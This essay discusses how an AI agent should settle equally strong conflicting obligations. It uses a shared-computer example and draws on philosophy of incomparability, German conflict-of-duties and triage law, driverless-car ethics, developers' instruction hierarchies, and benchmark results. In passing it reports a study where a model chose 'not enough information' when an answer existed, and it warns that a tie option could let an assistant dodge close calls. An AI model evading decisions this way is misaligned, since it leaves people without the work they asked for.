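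Misdiagnosis can also lead an agent to switch to a worse version of an option it passed up. Chang describes someone who can't rank a career in banking against one in interior design and arbitrarily picks design. She is then offered the same banking job without the year-end bonus. She still can't rank the two, so she picks again and takes the banking job. Each choice was permissible, but she ends up with a worse banking job than the one she could have had at the start. The assistant could do the same by picking Ben's run at 13:35 and switching at 13:45 to a slightly reduced version of Ana's. This risk doesn't arise when the claims are exactly equal, because the reduced version would then be worse than Ben's run. According to the encyclopedia, Broome answers that choosing design over the good banking job already amounted to rejecting the worse one. An assistant that has picked Ben's run should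 therefore keep to it unless something important changes.

### Take the Sugar

Incomparable options cause a further difficulty when chance is involved. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, begins with someone who has no preference between A and B, and whose lack of preference survives a "mild sweetening" of either. Here A can be Ana's grant run and B Ben's volunteer run. The sweetening is an extra error check that makes an analysis slightly better. The assistant must choose between two scripts before a fair coin lands:

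| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain script | Ana's run | Ben's run |
| Script with error check | Ben's run, checked | Ana's run, checked |

Both scripts give each researcher a one-in-two chance of getting the machine, but the second adds an error check for whoever gets it, so it seems obvious that the assistant should choose the second. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) sets out the rule behind this thought, *stochastic dominance*, which is to prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better results.

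The scripts can also be compared one side of the coin at a time. If it lands heads, the choice was between Ana's run and Ben's checked run. If it lands tails, the choice was between Ben's run and Ana's checked run. The assistant has no preference in either case, so the second script never produces a result it prefers to the first script's. A rule called *statewise maximality* therefore permits the assistant to have no preference between the scripts. If the claims were exactly equal, the conflict would disappear, because the checked run would be better on both heads and tails.

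Hare would choose the script with the error check, and Francis and Gustafsson agree. They deny that an agent may always adopt now the attitude it knows it will have once the coin has landed. If one gamble pays a bonus on heads and another pays the same bonus on tails, everybody should be indifferent between them before the toss, though nobody would be afterward. They also look at the considerations behind each result. Across the two sides of the coin, the scripts do equally well for the grant and the volunteers, so only the error check is left to weigh.

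This seems like good sense to me, and an agent that passed up an improvement with no downside would be hard to defend to either researcher. But philosophers have reached little consensus, and some reply that preferences with gaps of this kind are irrational.

### Checks before declaring a tie

Before treating two obligations as tied, an agent should check whether they really conflict and whether they differ in some way that matters.

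A third option is easy to overlook because a conflict is usually presented as a choice between two. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 two-option dilemmas and added a compromise and a "reframed" option that changed the terms of the conflict. People chose one of the additions about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. Fifteen language models chose one 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two sets of additions belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. The study shows that a choice that looks forced often stops looking that way once somebody suggests an alternative. It doesn't show that true ties are rare, since its dilemmas didn't have to be strict ones.

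The shared-machine case offers no third option as it stands. But suppose both analyses begin by cleaning the same data, which takes two and three-quarter hours, and then need fifteen minutes each. If the assistant starts by 13:45, it can clean the data once and finish both on time, in three and a quarter hours. An agent that compared only "Ana's job" with "Ben's job" would miss this option. An agent that finds such an option also has to check that it would work. Choi and colleagues found that model-written alternatives were generally better than human ones but involved a trade-off between structural quality and practical feasibility.

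*Dividing the good* fails here because a half-finished analysis is worthless, but a complete analysis of a sample of the data might be useful. If each analysis could run on a sample in an hour and forty minutes, both would fit in the time available. Whether that would satisfy the promises depends on what Ana and Ben need the results for.

*Doing one after the other* would take until 19:30, which helps only if one researcher can wait. The assistant should check, because the work may not be needed by the promised time. Ben may have chosen 17:00 only because the booking form had a field for a time. Two equally important claims can also have *unequal urgency*. If Ana's conference closes submissions at 17:00 and Ben presents on Thursday, the assistant should do Ana's work first.

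*Unequal reparability* is a difference in how much of each loss the agent can put right afterwards. Suppose both researchers need their results today and would lose about the same this afternoon without them. But Ana's data licence expires at midnight, so her analysis can never run after that, while Ben's can run tomorrow and recover most of what he lost. The assistant should run Ana's. In the original case both losses are equally permanent, so the tie remains. However, a permanent loss isn't evidence that the obligations are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses James Griffin's point that people can feel they have lost something irreplaceable even when they clearly preferred what they chose.

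The assistant should also check for a *waiver*, since the person who holds a claim can give it up. If Ben writes at 13:40 that his meeting is off and Ana can have the machine, the conflict is over. The assistant shouldn't presume a waiver just because Ben is easygoing. It should ask both researchers at once whether they would give up their claim, because asking only Ben would press him to give way. The other checks mostly use the assistant's own records and take seconds, but this one depends on a reply, so it needs a cut-off before 14:00.

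None of the checks reveals a relevant difference in the original case, so it is a true tie. An agent that keeps looking will find other differences, because no two requests are identical. Ana may write in fuller sentences, or Ben may have said please. A difference matters only if it affects what the agent owes someone or what that person could lose.

### How well language models recognise ambivalent cases

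In 2025, language models were poor at recognizing true ties. For *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas and wrote eleven descriptions of a character's values for each, 3,795 in all. They asked 14 models whether the character would find a given action acceptable, and the models could answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". In the ambivalent cases, the character endorsed both sides equally, so "ambiguous" was correct. On these cases, guessing would score about 33%. GPT-5 scored 24.06%, Claude 4 Sonnet 51.01%, and the best model, Mistral-123B, 62.90%. Two people who answered a sample of 50 situations scored 92.8% across all question types.

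GPT-5 scored below chance on the ambivalent cases because it tended to give definite answers. That tendency helped when the character was drawn to both sides but gave one priority. GPT-5 scored 95.36% on those cases, and Mistral-123B scored 85.22%. Models that reasoned at length before answering generally did better when one side had priority and worse when the character was ambivalent, though Claude 4 Sonnet was an exception. Some of these models wrote that an action "might be acceptable" and then answered no. *CLASH* tests whether a model can recognize ambivalence in a description, which is easier in one way than an agent's task, because the description states that the character values both sides equally.

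*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B on questions about people's preferences, some of which could not be settled from the information supplied. The models were far less accurate on those than on matched questions that had an answer, and their accuracy was close to zero in several settings. One task gave a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When the ranking left this open, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that was the only item in it and the other bundle had twenty. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

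On a different task, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite mistake. They stopped searching early and declared two items incomparable when the stated preferences did rank them. An explicit "not enough information" option helped Gemini spot open questions, but it led Claude to choose it even when an answer existed. Simply telling the assistant that it may report a tie could therefore let it avoid deciding close calls.

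The failure may lie partly in how models turn what they represent into an answer. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, and found that open models represent the tension in a moral dilemma rather than a verdict already reached. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain models' inconsistent choices. If it could, a model that chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model broke this rule to a significant degree, and several rankings predicted the choices better than one. Having several rankings resembles Wang's proposal to score options with several sets of weights, except that nothing in the model compares the rankings and reports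 when they conflict.

Without such a report, an irrelevant detail can settle the choice. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added morally irrelevant material to scenarios with no clearly right answer, which shifted the probability that a model would choose a given action by between 10.20% and 20.89% on average. If Ben mentions his bad morning, that could decide who gets the machine.

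## The conflict-of-duties doctrine in criminal law

When someone can help only one of two people in need and the other dies, a criminal court has to decide whether to punish the person who chose. German law has a defence for such cases called *Pflichtenkollision*, or conflict of duties, and its conditions closely resemble those of a tie between obligations. Lawyers have also had to settle practical questions that philosophers can leave alone, such as whether the person left without help may use force.

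### When the defence applies

A father sees his two children drowning and can reach only one of them. Hefendehl (2023), in *Der rechtfertigende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 2)*, uses this example to teach the defence to law students in Freiburg. Under section 13 of the German Criminal Code, a person can commit homicide by doing nothing if they had a special legal duty to prevent the death, as a parent has. On the face of it, then, a father who pulls out his daughter has killed his son by omission. He escapes liability if four conditions hold:

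1. The law places at least two duties to act on the same person.
2. That person can fulfil either duty, but only at the expense of the other.
3. The duties have equal rank.
4. The person fulfils one of them.

A father who stays on the bank and saves neither child fails the fourth condition and has no defence. Jansen, in *Pflichtenkollision bei Triage-Entscheidungen*, cites writers who would convict him of one homicide rather than two, because he could not have saved both. By the same reasoning, an assistant that left the laboratory's machine idle all afternoon would be responsible for only one missing analysis.

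The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest criminal court, recognised the defence in 1890. No statute contains it, but courts have applied it ever since as customary law. The defence rests on the Roman maxim that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. A judge can acquit the father on that basis without deciding whether both of his duties still bound him, the question that divides philosophers.

The first condition rules out conflicts with duties that might arise later. Suppose a doctor refuses a free ventilator to today's patient in case a more urgent patient arrives tomorrow. Jansen argues that the doctor has no conflict of duties, because her only duty is to the patient in front of her. Likewise, if Ana asks the assistant for the machine in the morning and Ben hasn't asked for anything, the assistant can't refuse her on the grounds that Ben might ask later.

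According to Hefendehl, a duty's rank depends on the value of what is in danger, the person's legal relationship to it, how close the danger is and how likely the harm is. Saving a life ranks above saving property. The role of the legal relationship is more disputed. Suppose a man's wife and her friend are both drowning, and he saves the friend. Most German lawyers would deny him the defence, because he had a special duty to protect his wife and owed the friend only the help that everyone owes a stranger in an emergency. Others object that the two women's lives have equal value, so the duties to save them must be equal too.

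Hefendehl reaches the majority's result with a shorter argument. The general duty to help strangers applies only when a person can help without violating other important duties. The husband could not, so he never had a duty to the friend, and there was no conflict. Similarly, the third researcher in the laboratory loses out because she has no claim. But the other duty must be important, so promising somebody a slide would not justify an agent in ignoring a stranger in mortal danger.

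### Why the written defence of necessity is not enough

German law also has a written defence of *necessity*, in section 34 of the Criminal Code. It lets a person commit what would otherwise be an offence to avert a present danger, if the act is an appropriate means of doing so and the interest protected *substantially* outweighs the one damaged. A doctor who leaves a minor injury untreated while she saves another patient's life can rely on section 34, but the father can't, because his daughter's life does not outweigh his son's.

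Some conflicts fall between these two. Jansen considers two patients in mortal danger, one in somewhat greater danger than the other. The difference isn't substantial, so section 34 does not apply, but she thinks the conflict-of-duties defence protects a doctor who meets the higher duty. In the laboratory, a loss of £505 against a loss of £500 would make one duty weightier than the other, but the difference would be far below the threshold for necessity.

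The reason for the victim's loss also differs between the two defences. Under section 34, as Jansen describes it, the victim has to put up with the damage because somebody else's interest weighs much more, and most German writers base this on a duty of solidarity between citizens. In a conflict of duties, the victim loses only because somebody had to lose. Ben can accept that reason without conceding that Ana's work mattered more than his.

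On the usual view, only section 34 can justify breaking a prohibition to help someone. In 1951 the jurist Hans Welzel imagined a railway switchman who sees a freight train heading for a crowded passenger train. He diverts it onto a siding, where it kills a group of track workers. Far fewer people die than otherwise would have, yet most German lawyers consider his act unlawful. His duty to rescue the passengers conflicted with a prohibition on killing the workers, so the conflict-of-duties defence does not cover him. Section 34 doesn't help either, because German courts and scholars refuse to weigh lives against one another, however many could be saved. Philippa Foot's trolley problem, the closest parallel in philosophy, has divided readers for decades, partly because many of them are willing to compare the number of deaths.

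### Offence, justification or excuse

German lawyers examine a crime in three stages, asking whether the conduct fits the definition of the offence, whether it was wrongful, and whether the person deserves blame. They agree that the father should go free but disagree about the stage at which the case fails. The answer makes almost no difference to him, but it matters to other people because German law allows force in defence of oneself or someone else only against an unlawful attack.

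Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients, and the family of the patient she has not chosen tries to seize it.

| Effect of the defence | Main reason | May the family use force? |
|---|---|---|
| No offence | The doctor did all that she could be required to do | No |
| Justification (the prevailing view) | No lawful alternative was open to her, so her choice was not wrongful | No |
| Excuse | Her choice was wrongful, but she does not deserve blame for it | Yes |

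People who favour an excuse argue that each patient could rightly demand to be saved, so the law should not stop either of them from enforcing that demand. Jäger and Gründel, in *Zur Notwendigkeit einer Neuorientierung bei der Beurteilung der rechtfertigenden Pflichtenkollision*, answer that any right one patient has, the other must have too. If both were armed, each could lawfully stop the doctor from treating the other, and neither would get the ventilator. Similarly, if Ana and Ben each had the right to cancel the other's run in the laboratory, they could keep cancelling until 14:00 had passed and both analyses were lost.

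This is a strong argument against letting the losing side take over, but it does not show whether the doctor's choice was right or wrong. Jansen addresses that separately, arguing that conduct can be unlawful only if the person could have acted lawfully instead. The doctor had a duty to each patient, but the law did not specify which to fulfil first, so her choice can't be unlawful.

Other lawyers think the case against the doctor should fail at the first stage. Some say she had just one duty from the start, to save one patient or the other, which is the legal version of Brink's disjunctive duty. Jansen objects that the doctor could have saved either patient, and that only saving both was impossible. Jäger instead treats the patients as a group in shared danger. Two people were going to die, the doctor halved the risk, and a person who reduces a risk has not caused the harm that remains.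 Jansen replies that a doctor who treated the less urgent patient would also have reduced the total risk, so on this reasoning the rank of the duties would no longer matter.

Another motive for the first-stage answer is that calling the choice justified can sound like approval of a patient's death. Finding no offence avoids this by attributing the death to the illness.

Most of these writers agree that Ben's unmet claim does not entitle him to seize the machine, and this is the practical point for an agent.

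### When prohibitions collide

Prohibitions can conflict, though the eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff held that they never do. A person can usually obey them all by doing nothing, but doing nothing is sometimes impossible. For example, a panicking crowd may push someone forward so that he must tread on one of two people who have fallen in front of him. Or, after a botched change to the road signs, four one-way streets may all lead into the same junction, so that a driver who reaches it can leave only by driving the wrong way down one of them.

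In *Conflicting Duties in Criminal Law*, Coca-Vila (2019) defines a conflict of duties as one between grounds of obligation that a person cannot satisfy together, whether those grounds require an act or forbid one. On his account, if one ground is stronger, it creates the only duty that the law can legitimately impose. If the grounds are equal, the person has only a disjunctive duty, which is to satisfy one or the other.

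On this account, the switchman's dilemma is a conflict of duties, but that alone does not acquit him, because he must still obey the stronger ground. Coca-Vila ranks the grounds by principles of autonomy and solidarity, not by adding up benefits, so the prohibition on killing the track workers can prevail even though more passengers would have died. An advantage of the wider definition is that lawyers can ask the same question in every case. On the usual view, they must decide whether something was an act or an omission before they know which defence to consider, and that can be surprisingly difficult.

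### Five patients and two ventilators

The COVID-19 pandemic made such cases a practical concern in *triage*, the sorting of patients when there are too few beds or machines for all of them. Suppose five patients who need ventilators reach a hospital together, and only two ventilators are free. The first patient is a twenty-year-old who refused vaccination and ignored travel warnings. The second is a vaccinated man of thirty-five with two small children. The third is a doctor of fifty-five who caught the virus from her patients, and the other two are elderly. All five need treatment equally urgently, and nobody can reliably estimate who would survive.

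The doctor on duty has five duties to act and can fulfil only two. She must fulfil two, because leaving a ventilator unused would be a crime. The criminal law allows her to choose any of the ten possible pairs of patients. She may put the vaccine refuser last or prefer the father for the sake of his children. She may save the infected doctor so that the doctor can go back to saving others. She may also draw lots, though she doesn't have to. Guidelines from medical associations recommend choosing the patients with the best prospects, but they are not legally binding. A doctor who ignored them might have trouble with her employer but would not be guilty of homicide.

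Lawyers disagree about whether a better chance of survival makes one duty rank higher. Jäger and Gründel quote a book on triage by Brech, who argues that the higher duty is the one that saves as many lives as possible. They reject this view, arguing that if lives cannot be weighed under section 34, it would be inconsistent to weigh them in a conflict of duties.

Jäger and Gründel also point to the risk of error. A doctor might judge two patients' prospects to be 60 to 40 and treat the one who seems better off, when the true figures are the other way round. On Brech's view, she has met the lower duty. Her mistake might protect her from a conviction for intentional killing, but she could still be convicted of negligent killing. Jäger and Gründel still expect doctors to try to save as many patients as they can, and they consider the medical guidelines sensible, but they don't think a doctor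 should have to follow the guidelines to avoid punishment. A doctor has no duty, however, to treat a patient who is beyond rescue, because treatment would be pointless.

The law therefore treats some duties as equal even though they are not tied in the sense defined earlier. The choice between two patients with chances of 60% and 40% is a close call at most, and many people would say that the first has the stronger claim. Jäger and Gründel have good reasons for keeping prosecutors from making that comparison. But it may still matter to the doctor, and an agent that treated every choice a court would tolerate as a tie would stop weighing its obligations too early.

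The defence is just as permissive about motives. According to Hefendehl, the choice between equal duties need not rest on conscience, or even on a respectable reason. The doctor keeps her defence even if she picks a patient out of prejudice. She has saved as many people as she could, so a conviction would punish her only for her attitude. The jurist Thomas Weigend disagrees where the choice is discriminatory or corrupt. Even the permissive view rules out only a homicide charge, and the discrimination may still be unlawful under another rule.

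### A newcomer and a patient already on the ventilator

Now suppose every ventilator is in use. One is keeping alive a man of eighty-three with serious existing illnesses. A man of thirty-five with two small children arrives, and his chances would be much better. May the doctor disconnect the older man?

The prevailing answer in Germany is no. Disconnecting him would be an act of killing, so the duty to treat the newcomer conflicts with a prohibition. Hefendehl reports a minority view, which Hoven and Hahn defend, that the ordinary conflict-of-duties defence should apply here too. Since section 13 treats omissions like acts when a person has a special duty to protect someone, they see no reason to put the prohibition first. They add that the line between acts and omissions is hard to draw and often depends on chance. For example, a ventilator might switch itself off unless someone pressed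 a button every hour. A doctor who let it stop would have omitted to continue treatment, whereas switching off an ordinary ventilator would be an act that ended it. It would be odd if the older man's legal protection depended on the design of the machine. Opponents reply that the Code does distinguish acts from omissions, since it allows a lighter sentence for an omission.

A better argument for the older man, which does not depend on this distinction, is that he already has the ventilator and so is no longer competing for it. He and his family have probably stopped looking for another hospital because they rely on his place in this one. He is like a shipwrecked passenger who has found a seat in a lifeboat. Only a much weightier interest could justify taking him off the ventilator, and no life is weightier than another. He loses this protection if his treatment becomes hopeless or if he recovers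 enough to be out of acute danger.

Tatjana Hörnle objects that a patient in intensive care, unlike a passenger in a lifeboat, continues to use a great deal of staff time. In its April 2020 guidance, the British Medical Association found no ethically significant difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment, other clinically relevant factors being equal. Swiss guidelines called for doctors to review each patient's treatment every forty-eight hours. Hefendehl mentions two further arguments for the older man. Priority for the patient already in treatment gives people security, and it gives everyone an equal chance of treatment because the time of arrival is a matter of chance. But arrival time is not entirely random, since people who live closer to the hospital get there sooner.

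The idea of a position already obtained is useful in the laboratory. Suppose the assistant starts Ana's run at 13:35, and at 13:50 Ben asks it to switch to his. The assistant still has time to start Ben's run, and Ana would lose only fifteen minutes of computing. But his claim is no stronger than hers, and she may have turned down another machine because her run had already started. The difference between losing £505 and losing £500 could have decided whose run to start, but it should not be a reason to stop Ana's run once it has begun.

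Ana's position is weaker than the older patient's in one respect, because many things can outweigh an afternoon's analysis and nothing can outweigh his life. If a doctor needed the machine at 13:50 to work out a patient's dose, the assistant should stop Ana's run.

### The rise and fall of section 5c

For almost three years, Germany also had a statute about triage. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the legislature had to protect disabled people from discrimination when intensive care was scarce. Parliament responded in December 2022 by adding section 5c to the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the section applied only to shortages caused at least partly by a communicable disease. Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two experienced doctors normally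 had to agree on the choice. The section also banned doctors from taking intensive care away from one patient to give it to another.

In its explanation of the bill, the government said that the section was not meant to change criminal law. A doctor who broke the section's rules on selection would therefore not necessarily lose the conflict-of-duties defence.

Fourteen doctors challenged section 5c, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in their favour on 23 September 2025. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) declares the section void and incompatible with the constitutional freedom to practise an occupation. Section 5c restricted how doctors work, and the federal parliament had no power to make such a rule because triage is a matter for the states. Two of the eight judges dissented. The ruling applies retroactively, so lawyers now treat the section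 as if it had never been in force.

The court did not decide whether the rules were acceptable, so the ruling does not permit doctors to disconnect one patient in favour of another. That question again falls under the general law of homicide and the arguments described above. The duty to protect disabled people also remains. The Berlin government acknowledged this in December 2025 in its reply to Wahlen's parliamentary question, *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025). It wanted all sixteen states to adopt the same rules and said the states were still discussing how to do so.

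The rules were still missing in April 2026, when the *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, from an alliance of disability organisations, urged the states to act and to keep the ban on disconnecting patients. It also opposed ranking patients by their chances once each had a real prospect of surviving intensive care. Avoiding such rankings would protect people from biased estimates, but it would also leave more patients with equal claims, making it more important to have a way of choosing among them. A uniform approach to triage was on the agenda of the state health ministers' June meeting, according to the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026).

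### From the doctor to the program

An AI agent cannot go to prison, and the assistant's broken promise is not a crime, so the agent could borrow only a standard of conduct from the doctrine. But the doctrine mainly settles when a doctor escapes punishment. If she may lawfully choose any of the ten pairs of patients, it does not help her choose among them. For the assistant, it only confirms the disjunctive duty.

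The doctor's freedom to act on a bad motive should not extend to AI agents. German lawyers grant it because they do not want to convict her for an attitude, but a developer's rule isn't an attitude. If software always puts researchers with foreign names second, people can test for that rule, object to it and have it changed without punishing anybody for homicide. The software also repeats its choice wherever it runs, whereas the doctor makes hers once.

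German writers on autonomous vehicles have considered choices made in advance. Suppose a driverless car can't stop in time and must either hit several people in the road or swerve and kill one pedestrian on the pavement. Many of these writers apply the switchman's case directly and say it would be unlawful to program the car to swerve. The programmer might be guilty of manslaughter, without the excuse of having acted under the pressure of the moment.

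Other writers think the comparison fails. The switchman decides the fate of particular people, and the workers on the siding were safe until he acted. A programmer decides months or years earlier, about an accident that may never happen and people nobody can yet identify. At that point nobody has a safe position to lose. The programmer also can't leave the outcome to fate, because the car follows its programming whether it swerves or carries straight on. On a bend, it isn't clear whether "straight on" means following the road or leaving it. The programmer therefore faces conflicting prohibitions, like the man in the crowd, and should have the same defence.

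One objection is that the programmer could refuse to write the software, whereas the man in the crowd has to put his foot somewhere. But then people would go on driving, and human error causes about 88% of road accidents in Germany. Defenders of programming accept a rule if it lowers everyone's risk in advance, even though it will turn out badly for some people. They compare it to a seat belt, which makes things worse in about one accident in a hundred but saves many more lives. A rule that protected the young at the expense of the old would fail this test because it would raise the risk for the old. The issue remains highly controversial in Germany.

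This test is useful for rules about ties. If Ben's shift starts an hour after Ana's, a first-come, first-served rule gives him worse prospects of getting the machine even before anyone has booked it, so he could have objected to the rule on the day it was written. The same reasoning applies to interruptions. If the laboratory announces in advance that urgent clinical work can displace a running job, Ana was never guaranteed the machine against such work, and she can plan accordingly.

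Car makers also have a commercial reason to favour the people inside the car, since buyers may avoid a vehicle that would sacrifice them. But the occupants already gain the most from the technology, so it seems unfair to shift the remaining danger to people outside. A company that sells an AI agent could be similarly tempted to favour whichever principal pays. If Ana's grant pays for the assistant's subscription, an agreed policy may entitle her to more machine time. Without such a policy, the funding does not affect the promise to Ben.

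One proposal would spare the programmer from choosing by giving the car a random number generator. Critics reply that a computer cannot produce true randomness from its program alone, so it would need an outside physical source, and that random decisions would be no better anyway. The need for an outside source is an engineering problem. The second objection is serious for a car, because its options may differ in how many people they injure, and a random choice would ignore that. It has much less force in a true tie, where no other method could pick a better option either.

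The other proposal is to hand control back to a human at the last moment. In traffic this would probably make things worse, because a passenger who looks up from a book has no time to think. The assistant has half an hour, so this objection doesn't apply to it in the same way.

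## Fixed tie-breaking rules: rank, order of arrival and latest instruction

A laboratory could write rules for its assistant in advance, just as programmers write a driverless car's rules long before any accident. The assistant could then apply a rule immediately at 13:30, and both researchers could read it beforehand. Companies that build language models already publish rules for conflicting instructions, but most of these rank the people who give the instructions, which doesn't help when two people have the same rank.

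### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sorts instructions into five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root rules, which nobody can override; OpenAI's system rules; instructions from application developers; instructions from users; and guidelines that context alone can override. Text from a file or software tool has no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. So if the assistant collects Ana's and Ben's requests from an inbox, neither counts as an instruction until the laboratory tells the assistant to treat it as one. The laboratory could add a rule for conflicts at the same time.

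*Our approach to the Model Spec* gives one reason OpenAI prefers a fixed order to the model's own judgment. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey whichever instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Under the 2025 document, an instruction lapses if a later one at the same level contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, summarises the order within a level as explicit instructions over implicit ones, then later over earlier. When two principles at the top level, root, conflict, the model should instead default to inaction. That suits root principles, which are mostly prohibitions, but an agent that applied the rule to two conflicting promises would do nothing and break both.

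OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations that their instructions don't cover. The new version's updated chain of command sets out how to resolve conflicts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", so later messages probably still take priority over earlier ones. He also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases.

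Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves more to the business that deploys the model. The business can tell Claude how to prioritise its users, and can put one user in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its resources. If the business's own instructions conflict, Claude should lean towards the more cautious one. Neither provision helps with the shared machine, because the laboratory has given no order of priority and running Ana's analysis is no more cautious than running Ben's.

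### One person's change of mind and two people's claims

Suppose Ana is the only person using the assistant. At 09:00 she asks for an analysis of the March data, and at 09:20 she asks for April instead. The assistant should follow the latest instruction without asking her to confirm it, because the results are for her and she can give up her claim to the first set.

A message from Ben at 09:20 is different, because Ben can't give up Ana's claim for her. But software typically combines both researchers' messages under a single "user" role, so the model may treat Ben's request as Ana changing her mind. Ana's request could also disappear from a long ChatGPT conversation, because when a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software shortens it and favours the newest and most relevant material.

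A careful model might deny that Ben's request replaces Ana's. Two requests for results by 17:00 don't contradict each other, and these two conflict only because of the outage, so on this reading both still apply. OpenAI tells a model that can't fulfil an instruction to say so explicitly and then try to follow the rest. But the assistant can fulfil either instruction, just not both, and the provision doesn't identify which one to drop.

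Giving priority to the latest message would also cause trouble once the researchers understood the rule. Suppose the assistant starts Ana's run at 13:35, then switches to Ben's when he writes at 13:45. Ana writes at 13:55 and it switches back, which would still give her results at 16:55. Then Ben writes at 14:05. If the assistant switches again, it will finish his analysis at 17:05 and break both promises. A sensible assistant would ignore Ben's second message, but then both researchers would have a reason to write at 13:59, just before it is too late to switch.

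The obvious fix is to let each person's later messages replace only their own earlier ones. The assistant then needs to know reliably who sent each message. Yang and colleagues recommend message formats that record identity, authority and origin separately, so that the model doesn't have to infer them from the text. Ana and Ben can then each change their own request without affecting the other's. But at 13:30 each of them still has one current request, and the assistant still needs a way to choose between them.

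### Why weights do not settle a tie

Rank is the other common rule. In the weighted sum from the first section, each person's rank becomes a weight, and the agent picks the permitted action with the highest total. Yang and colleagues use a scale of authority from 1 for an intern to 10 for the most senior executives, with 4 for a senior engineer or data scientist. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, turn such scores into weights by dividing each person's share by the total:

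w(Ana) = f(a) / (f(a) + f(b))

Here *a* and *b* are Ana's and Ben's authority scores, and *f* is any function that rises with authority. For example, *f* could leave the scores unchanged, or square them to favour senior people more. A finished analysis is worth 1 and an unfinished one 0, so the total for each run equals the weight of the person it serves.

| Ana's and Ben's scores | Function | Total if Ana's run goes ahead | Total if Ben's run goes ahead |
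|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | Any | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 and 2 | Score as it stands | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 and 2 | Score squared | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4.1 and 4 | Score as it stands | 0.51 | 0.49 |

If the scores are equal, the choice of function makes no difference, because each researcher gets exactly half the weight. Breaking the tie with a small adjustment is dangerous. In the last row, Ana has only 51% of the weight, but she gets the machine in every conflict because the agent always chooses the higher total. A developer who added 0.1 to Ana's score to stop the program from stalling would have ranked her above Ben permanently. Breaking ties alphabetically would have the same effect.

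Yang and colleagues warn that ranking by seniority can reinforce existing imbalances of power. They would prefer to derive authority from an explicit policy, based for example on who owns a task or what people have consented to, and they want users to be able to contest the result. Such a policy would settle many conflicts, but two people with equal standing under it would still be tied.

### How well models follow a ranking

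To learn whether models apply such rules correctly, Yang and colleagues built the benchmark Muses-Bench and tested 26 models on three kinds of office work. In the first, between two and ten people with stated levels of authority send requests, and the model has to decide which to accept. Separate scenarios test whether it then follows instructions properly, such as keeping a report under 100 words. In the second, the model guards information that only some people may see. In the third, it arranges a meeting.

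Scores for choosing which requests to accept ranged from 14.8 out of 100 for the small open model Llama-3-8B to 97.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. Models lose points both for accepting requests they should refuse and for refusing requests they should accept. GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1 and accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have. Meetings were harder to schedule, and the best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases.

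Models also carried out instructions less accurately when people's requests conflicted:

| Model | Requests compatible | Requests in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |

The conflict may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues tested four models on the conflict scenarios with only the request of a top-ranked user included. If the competing requests had caused the errors, accuracy should have risen. It rose by 11.0 percentage points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, but hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the stronger models, the drop may instead reflect harder tasks in the conflict scenarios.

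Stating the rule more fully did not reliably help either. When the researchers added a register of everyone's identity and authority and an explicit procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B gained 7.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.8. The changes for the other two models were too small to distinguish from chance. Job titles also had some influence. In another version, the researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and explained in the prompt that authority depended on who owned the task. Three models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points. If a laboratory declares Ana and Ben equal, its assistant might therefore still favour whichever of them has the more senior title.

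None of these scenarios is a tie. Under the prompt, the model must prioritise the user with higher authority if instructions conflict, and satisfy everyone if they don't. The prompt has no rule for conflicting requests from two people of equal authority. The meeting task comes closest, because everyone has equal weight, but a meeting counts as a success only if every required person can attend, so the model never has to choose whom to leave out. Yang and colleagues say they test whether models comply with explicit policies, so even a perfect score would not show how a model treats Ana and Ben.

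The meeting task does show that models have trouble keeping track of separate people. Success rose by 15 to 32 points when a single organiser answered for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints. An assistant that loses track of who said what will struggle to apply any rule that depends on who made which request.

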